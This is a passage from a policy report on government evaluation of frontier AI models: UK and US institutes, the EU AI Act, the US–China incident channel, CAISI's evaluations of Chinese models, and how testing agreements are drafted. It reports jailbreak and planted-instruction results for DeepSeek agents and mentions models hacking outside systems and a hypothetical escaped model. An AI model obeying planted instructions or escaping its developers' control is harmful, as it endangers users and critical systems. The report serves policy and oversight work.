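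| US–UK testing partnership | The two governments' testing bodies | Only what the company has agreed to | Begun in 2024; joint work on company safeguards reported in 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The 27 EU countries and developers that sell there | Risk assessments, incident reports and access for evaluation | The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.

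Its work is technical. The July guidance, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out the full extent of a model's abilities. This could matter a lot to countries without access. If the British and Japanese institutes measure the same thing in the same way, Japan can rely on a British result and a company need not undergo ten sets of tests. But the members do not all want the same thing from the network. The US center takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

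The partnership between Britain and the United States is closer. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a 2024 memorandum in which the two governments agreed to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. Companies have since worked with both at once. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how the British and American testing bodies had probed their safeguards. Two testers can catch each other's mistakes. They also give each other some protection from politics, since a company or minister who dislikes an American finding would have to explain away the British one as well.

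The EU's AI Act places legal duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

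The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and generally bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, still has to obey the Act. If the Commission cannot get the information it needs, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

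A body above the national level can have real legal power if governments have already granted it. The EU spent decades building institutions that its members obey, and the rest of the world has nothing like them. Unlike the US government, the European Commission has no large intelligence service of its own and depends on what member states choose to share. It can compel access to a model, but it may find it harder to judge what the model adds to a weapons program.

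### Britain as a second national model

Britain secured promises of access to AI models before it had an institute to test them. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to the government for research and safety purposes, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, leading companies agreed voluntarily to let government institutes test new models before release, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*.

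The UK AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. Its 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind goes beyond testing. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and ideas, joint publications, and research on monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* describes a broader agreement that also gives British scientists priority access to the company's scientific tools. Because Britain negotiates over security and economic opportunity together, both sides have more reason to maintain the relationship, but the government also has more reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

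The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and companies work with it voluntarily, as they do with the US center. It cannot require a developer to share a model, fine one that refuses, or delay a release.

American companies have several reasons to let the UK's AI Security Institute test their models. Location helps, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices there. The institute also employs specialists in breaking safeguards and has had a much larger budget than the US center. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it describes its aims as informing governments and helping developers strengthen their security. A company that submits a model gets expert criticism and can tell customers that an outside government has examined it. The company also risks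 little, because the testers cannot block the launch.

That last reason makes it harder to strengthen the institute. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the US and China but treads "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave UK AISI power to stop a release, companies might share less with it voluntarily, or launch later in Britain than elsewhere. The EU can take that risk more easily because its market is several times larger. Britain might do better to make access compulsory but leave release decisions to a separate regulator, so that the institute's researchers could keep cooperating with the companies.

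After UK AISI tested Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. She planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In September 2026, Altman expressed a more international view than his 2024 post suggests, telling Axios that he expects close work between companies and the institutes "in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere in the world" to become more important.

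### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks excluded controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for these alerts and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

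Suppose an American company loses control of a model, which then breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Beijing could mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt message from Washington through a channel between the two governments, with enough detail for Chinese engineers to check, might prevent retaliation. No existing international agency could send that message with the same authority, because only the US government can credibly say that it did not order the attack.

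Nobody has said publicly who would staff the agreement's alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each government also decides for itself whether to report an embarrassing incident, and it can't report an escape that a company has kept secret from it. An international alert system therefore relies on good domestic reporting, and in the United States the mandatory reports on frontier models currently go to California.

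Days after the announcement, Trump said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Bessent nonetheless wanted the November dialogue to cover methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement the next day while insisting that American labs had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

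Even so, the channel is evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI, at least on a narrow matter where each side gains from getting accurate information quickly and neither has to give the other access to its laboratories. An agreement to inspect each other's unreleased models would require much more of them, and the September announcement includes nothing close to it.

### Who learned first about the cryptography weaknesses

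Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and they are withholding their methods. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

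Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. When asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA". Both companies have agreements with Britain's testers, but the US government is the only one their joint statement mentions reporting to.

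Much of this supports relying on national bodies. The companies knew whom to call, and the NSA has mathematicians who can assess such a claim in secret. If the companies had sent their methods to an agency that included every country, some members would have tried to use them. The government could also share the information with Britain, a trusted ally, which could then reach its own conclusions. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must switch by the end of 2030, even though Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish by mid-2027.

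But the same algorithms protect banks and hospitals in countries that got no classified briefing. Their officials had to rely on confusing public statements. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards. Two days later, the NSA called for urgency, while US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how severe the danger was.

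The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used cryptography is more useful to it while other countries remain exposed. Nothing public suggests that the agency exploited this one, and it did issue a warning. But outsiders cannot tell how long it knew before warning others, because Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

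An international arrangement could reduce that problem without spreading the method. Governments could agree that when one of them learns of a flaw in cryptography that others rely on, it will tell the rest within a fixed number of days which systems to replace. The other governments would need to know which algorithms to abandon and how urgently, but not how to break them. Even a warning without technical details gives attackers a hint about where to look, so the deadline would have to leave time for the most exposed systems to switch first. Currently, the United States decides which countries to warn early and how much to tell them.

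## Deciding what the testing is for: safety, security or US leadership

How early a government warns other countries about a flaw in their cryptography depends partly on what it thinks its AI testing is for. An agency has good reason to warn foreign hospitals if its job is to protect the public, and less if its job is to keep its own country ahead. The Commerce Department has given the US center both jobs without ranking them.

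### How the center's purpose changed

In May 2024 the US AI Safety Institute published a strategic vision with two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that "safety fosters innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. She also wanted the rules for AI to come from societies that uphold human rights, so rivalry with authoritarian governments was a concern from the start, but she saw safety as one way for a country to lead.

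Howard Lutnick's statement of June 2025 put innovation first and told the center to protect it, partly from regulators. Paulo Carvao (2025) described a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found the wording somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators. The center's work with companies, such as testing agreements and voluntary guidelines, continued. However, three of the six tasks NIST lists for the center now concern foreign rivals or foreign regulators. The center opposes foreign regulation and promotes American standards, reports on the state of international competition, and looks for backdoors and covert influence in adversaries' systems.

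Evaluating national security risks is the task closest to the center's old mission, and in this work the center must concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The phrase could mean any risk that a tester might demonstrate in an experiment, or only risks that somebody has already demonstrated. A measurement agency can reasonably ask for evidence, but under the narrower reading the center would wait for proof of a danger before running the tests that could provide it. Loss of control would probably not have counted as a demonstrated risk in June 2025, about a year before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems.

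The White House added detail in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, as quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). It gives the center tasks that serve several purposes, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The center should study how far Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points, and help other agencies gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It should also join a safety research program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems, which the plan justifies on the grounds that the military can't rely on systems whose behavior nobody can predict.

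*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) puts the plan's section on evaluating frontier models for national security risks at the top of its list. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the center's findings could eventually lead to regulation.

### What "US leadership" can mean

A country can lead in AI by having the most capable models or the most users, by setting the standards others follow, or by being the best at making models safe. American officials have meant different things by winning the AI race. In the Biden administration, many worried about which country would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. David Sacks, later President Trump's AI adviser, cared more about whose technology the world used. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI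 race*, he defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

The two definitions lead to opposite policies on chips. If the aim is to have the most capable models, the United States should keep its best chips from China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how export controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. But the controls also pushed Chinese developers toward models that need less computing power, many of which anyone can download. Cheap, downloadable models compete strongly for users around the world. Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia therefore argued that America does better when others, including China, build on American chips, even though selling them helps Chinese developers catch up.

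Open-weight models raise a similar conflict between use and safety. The Action Plan encourages American companies to release these models because the models could become global standards in business and research. But nobody can recall a released model if a tester later finds that it helps people make weapons.

The export directive of June 2026 carried the opposite risk. It may have improved security, but a foreign bank choosing a supplier might now prefer a weaker model that the US government can't switch off. Resisting foreign regulation makes American models easier to sell, but it could also make other governments slower to adopt technical standards from a country that campaigns against their safety rules.

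### Whether a lead makes AI safer

A serious argument for including leadership in a safety mandate is that a lead gives a country time for testing. A country eight months ahead can spend a month testing a model and still be seven months ahead. If it were level with a careless rival, that month's delay might put the rival ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an "entente" in which allied democracies build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation.

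On this reasoning, the 30 days of government access in the June order would do little harm to US leadership. If the United States is far ahead, it is unlikely to lose its lead because of a month of testing.

A lead over China only helps if somebody uses it for safety, though. Even when the country is ahead, a company whose closest competitor is also American may feel that it has no time to spare. An agreement or a law that applied to all American AI companies could let them use the national lead for testing. Without one, the lead may simply grow, or the companies may use it up competing with each other.

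The country that leads in AI may also set the norms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety would be for any other nation to set the global standard, Transformer reported. He has a point, since foreign buyers who want the best model will often accept the terms that come with it, and other countries' testers borrow methods from those with the most experience. But if the United States led with a standard designed mainly to keep regulation light, other countries would end up with light regulation too, and their safety might not improve.

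### The case against race language

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carries its own risks, including pressure to cut corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the US–China race for global dominance is largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who profit from it. He writes that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

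Transformer, whose reporter wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, notes that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. It also notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they are pursuing AGI, and a government can change its plans faster than a rival can detect the change. "Fiction" is probably too strong a word for a contest in which the Chinese companies are a few months behind, but it better fits the claim that Beijing is racing for a decisive victory.

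There is good evidence that companies use the race with China as an argument against regulation. During the debate over SB 1047, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the government on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar language from Anthropic and Google. None of this proves that any particular company skipped a test.

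The evidence that rivals respond in kind is weaker. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which US technology controls and Chinese retaliation reinforce each other. In the war games reported in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), countries that fell behind often started conflicts before the leader could lock in its advantage. The players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, but this is evidence of what the players expected of Beijing and only weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

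Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the most recent version of the scholarly case against racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a country that races may lose, provoke a war, or build an AI far more intelligent than people that nobody can control. A race makes loss of control more likely because each side skimps on safety to stay ahead, and even the winner could lose control. They conclude that the United States should work on safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run.

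The disagreement depends largely on whether China would race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concedes that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible and argues that deterrence and cooperation can influence the opponent's choice. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that a first superintelligence would bring decisive military power only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Someone who expects slower progress can reject that argument, but then has less reason to think coming first is so important.

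The US government acted on both views in the summer of 2026. The Internet Governance Project (2026) described a conflict in June and July between the belief that AI is dangerous enough to slow down and the belief that America must speed up to beat China. The early-access framework and the export directive both date from June.

### The center's evaluations of Chinese models

Rendall and colleagues also point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, so rivals may misjudge who is ahead. Public measurements could make such mistakes less likely, and the center has published several.

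| Chinese model | Published | Main US models compared | Tests | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Eight ability benchmarks, plus censorship | 40% on the hacking test Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
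| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Nine ability benchmarks, plus cost | About eight months |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Nine ability benchmarks, plus hijacking and safeguards | About six months overall, four in cyber |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Leading US cyber models | Exploit writing and a simulated network attack | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 |

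The first evaluation had the most political presentation. Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". Some findings concerned safety or security. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on US models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Other findings concerned the market, including a 35% cost advantage for an American model. That figure covered only one US reference model, so it did not show that American models were cheaper in general.

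CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The comparison included GPT-5 and Opus 4, which CAISI called older models, so the results may understate how far Kimi trailed the best American models at the time. The gap also depended heavily on the subject, and Kimi beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also reported low adoption, but it counted downloads from one website, which excludes people who use the model through an online service.

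By May 2026 the center was expressing the gap in months, using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI (2026) fitted these values to the results and put the models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looked for when American models had been at DeepSeek's level and found a match in GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

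DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI replied that it had chosen its tests before seeing the results and had included some private ones, which no developer could have trained on. This is a good answer to suspicions that CAISI picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. But outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench, its private test of translating software between programming languages. The result also depends on the weighting. Five subjects counted equally, so the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, on which DeepSeek scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5, made up a fifth of the result.

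CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, which was released six months earlier, and with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, which was released four months earlier. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivaled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost. These ratings differ partly because they are based on different tasks.

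CAISI also tested the American models with their outer filters switched off, which is the right way to judge which country's developers are ahead. But the public versions of those models have the filters on, while anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove its safeguards. Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten exploit-writing tasks. The gap in hacking ability available to criminals is therefore probably smaller than the gap CAISI measured.

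*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did not give Kimi K3's lag in months. The two institutes had to estimate the model's overall cyber skill from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and their simulated company network had no defenders. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own, published six days earlier, which is another reason for caution. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than expected from its general reputation.

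### Whether the gap has narrowed

The center's figures show the overall lag falling from eight months to six between May and July 2026, but much of that drop may come from a change of tests. The July results omit the abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored almost the same on the software and science tests that both took. On PortBench, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek 44%. If the tests had stayed the same, similar scores two months later would suggest a longer lag.

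The gap in cyber ability does seem to be narrowing. The British institute's estimates support this, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests within weeks. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 effectively tied Kimi K3 on an independent index of general ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai was worried enough about the new model's hacking skills to delay the release of its weights to allow for safety testing, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a Chinese rival will never slow down. The center has since stopped publishing its results, so its figures can't show what happened in the autumn.

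### What to write into the mandate

The published evaluations suggest that a body with a competitive mission can still report unwelcome facts. In May 2026 the center found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Both results undercut the message of September 2025. But a mandate should remove the temptation to withhold such results where it can, rather than rely on the staff's integrity.

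If testing is meant to protect people, the tester's first duty should be to find out whether a model, whoever built it, could cause serious harm. The mandate should cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and let testers investigate a plausible danger before anyone has demonstrated it. It should require the same danger tests for American and foreign models, as far as access allows, and make the center choose its benchmarks before it sees the scores. Any campaigning against foreign regulation should be left to trade officials, because a foreign government has little reason to trust a safety finding from an office that is also lobbying it.

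Comparing countries is harder to move elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that would study security risks, develop standards and support both export promotion and export controls. It argues that this work needs the same scarce experts, and notes that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries. Splitting these experts between two laboratories would be wasteful. They could share equipment and methods in one laboratory, while a separate office with its own budget and no say over the safety findings wrote the reports on competition.

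A report that gives a model's rank without saying what the model can do is one sign that concern about competition is displacing concern about danger. Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the American leaders, but in one of ten attempts it completed the entire simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. Knowing that American models would do this better doesn't help a company with such a network.

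A center's choice of tests is another sign of its priorities. High-school mathematics problems, on which GLM-5.2 and its American rivals all score above 94%, barely distinguish the leading models any more and reveal almost nothing about weapons. If a center keeps running them while its biology tests go out of date, it has its priorities wrong. The US center has published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations, so the public can't see how it divides its effort. Congress could require it to report each year how much staff time and computing power went to finding dangers and how much to comparing countries. The report could also be required to include how many new American models reached the public before the center had tested them.

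## Writing the agreement between government and company

Whatever its mandate, the US center can examine only what a company has agreed to show it. The agreement specifies which models the testers see, for how long and in what form, and who else hears about the results.

Neither the government nor the companies have published the agreements. Most of what the public knows comes from two short NIST announcements, the second of which covered the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Six days after it was posted, on 11 May 2026, reporters who checked the link found an error message, and the link later redirected to the center's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Commerce Department had removed only a press release, and copies of it survive. In an August letter from the House Select Committee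 on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal.

The table combines what NIST disclosed in August 2024 with what NIST disclosed in May 2026.

| Clause | August 2024 | May 2026 | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models" | Frontier models, some still unreleased | Who decides whether a model counts |
| Start of access | Before and after release | Before and after release | The number of days |
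| Kind of access | Access to the models | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether companies must supply such versions |
| Government participants | The institute | Evaluators from across government | Which agencies see which models |
| Secrecy | Nothing | Testing in classified settings | Confidentiality terms |
| Feedback | Suggested safety improvements, with British help | Information-sharing and voluntary improvements | Whether a company must reply |
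| Publication | Nothing | Nothing | All terms |
| Exit | Nothing | Nothing | All terms |

### Which models count

The company will usually be the one to interpret the phrase "major new models", because outsiders don't know what it is building. A threshold of computing power, like the one in the state laws, is easier to check, but Newsom objected that such a threshold misses small, specialized models. A test of dangerous abilities would catch those, but somebody would have to run it before anyone knew whether the agreement applied.

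An agreement can also define which models it covers by comparing them with existing ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the commitments companies made in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release a model far better than its last one without any of the commitments applying. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful overall than the company's own best. The September version suits an agreement with a single company, because neither side has to judge the whole industry. It still misses a weaker model that does one dangerous thing unusually well, so the testers should also be able to ask for a particular model and get a written reason if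 the company refuses.

An agreement could also cover models that a company hasn't released. The systems that found the cryptography weaknesses announced in December 2026 were unreleased. A thief could steal such a model, or its developer could lose control of it. The center has tested some unreleased models, though it isn't known whether the companies had to submit them. Companies can reasonably object that they train many experimental versions and abandon most of them. A drafter could meet that objection by covering an internal model only once staff start using it for routine work.

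### When access begins

If an agreement promises only access before release, a company can keep it by handing over a model the day before launch. A fixed minimum testing period, such as three weeks, would prevent that. Companies dislike fixed periods because launch dates move when a rival launches first, and because their engineers often keep changing a model until the last few days. Those late changes also make early access less useful to testers, since results from an unfinished version may not hold for the finished one.

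Giving testers access in two stages would help with both problems. They could prepare their tests on an early version, then have a shorter guaranteed period with the version the company plans to release. The June 2026 order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee testers any time.

Access after release also matters because a company may connect a model to new tools, or let it work unattended for longer, without changing its name. An agreement can list the changes that require new testing. If it doesn't, people in October may still be reassured by a March test that found no problems, even though the system now works quite differently.

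### What the testers can use

An ordinary account on the public version costs the company almost nothing and lets testers see what a customer sees. Companies also frequently supply the center with a version that has reduced safeguards, which reveals more but is dangerous if it leaks. An agreement could require companies to supply that version for the tests that need it, mainly those on weapons and hacking.

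Internal information may be just as useful. If testers can read the company's own test results and a description of its safeguards, they can skip work the company has done well and focus on what it missed. They can also check the company's public statements against its private ones, which is one reason its lawyers may resist sharing this information.

The most demanding option is to give the government the model's weights. Testers could then work on their own classified computers without showing the company their questions, but the company would have to trust officials to guard its most valuable asset. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between the center and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation between organizations. They are studying evaluation methods that keep the model, the data or the benchmark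 confidential. If these methods work on frontier models, the government could test a model without receiving its weights or revealing the test questions to the company.

### Who in government may take part

An agreement can limit access to the center's own staff or open it to other agencies. The US government has chosen the second course. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with the center in the chair. The first members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included:

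- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office;
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, including CISA, its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks, and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Their work covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

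The case for including many agencies is that the center needs their expertise. It could not hire enough nuclear physicists and virologists to replace the national laboratories. But some of these agencies have other uses for what they learn. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, and the Defense Department buys AI systems from some of the companies whose models it helps to test. The Commerce Department contains both the center and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A company will presumably be less candid if anything it shows a tester can reach an official who might restrict its sales.

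An agreement can deal with this by limiting what test access is used for as well as who has it. For example, it could bar agencies from using test access to plan operations or negotiate purchases, while still letting testers report a serious danger to anyone with the power to act on it. Naming the center as the only partner would protect a company less than it might expect. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The signatories may end up dealing with different people under the same agreement.

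### Secrecy

Both the company's methods and the government's knowledge of weapons need protection. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, so officials can use questions they could never put to a model on a company's ordinary servers. But company engineers without security clearances may learn that their model failed without learning how, which makes the failure hard to fix. An agreement can require the company to keep a few cleared engineers, or require the government to write an unclassified summary of each serious finding.

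None of this justifies keeping the agreement itself secret. Official secrecy has already extended to a related document, the voluntary framework that officials wrote under the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted the framework at a White House meeting in early August, but that the administration did not plan to publish it and smaller AI labs were unhappy. Labs need to see the framework's thresholds to tell whether their next models will cross them.

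In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. In September the two sides narrowed the request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 records totaling 60 pages. Of these, 28 were messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release. The government argued that the names came from confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold them. It also withheld the seven-page framework, partly for national security reasons.

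Some of those seven pages might help an attacker, but a minimum testing period or a rule about which officials may see a model would not. A better-drafted agreement would put such terms in a public document and the technical details in a confidential annex.

### Feedback and publication

In 2024 the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. The company decides what to do with a suggestion, which is sensible for minor findings because the developer knows its system better than the testers do and some fixes make a model worse at legitimate work. For serious findings, the agreement could require the company to state in writing, before release, what it has changed and why it rejected the rest. This would take a few days of work and would not give the testers a veto. After an accident, investigators could use the written answer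 to learn whether the company had known about the problem.

Publication is harder to settle. If testers publish everything, they may help attackers, and companies may stop sharing their most sensitive models. If only the company publishes, it can release only the flattering findings. As a compromise, the center could publish a summary by a fixed date. The company would have time beforehand to point out trade secrets and factual errors, but it could not stop publication.

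Even a right to publish may not be enough, because the government itself can prevent publication. Khanna cited press reports in his letter and asked why the center "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports". In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Whoever runs the center can choose not to use a right to publish. If a public agreement required the center to publish, people could at least see that it was in breach when it didn't.

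### Leaving and renegotiating

Companies sign more readily if they can leave easily, but a company that can leave overnight could do so as soon as the testers find something awkward. A notice period of, say, 90 days would cover most launches already in preparation. The confidentiality terms should outlast the agreement, so that what a company has already shown the government stays protected after it leaves. The agreement should also require a public announcement when a party leaves.

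Changes to the text should get the same treatment. According to NIST, the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Agreements should change as models do, and a new administration will want its own priorities in them. But outsiders can't compare the two versions, so the public doesn't know whether the testers gained or lost access.

### What a memorandum binds

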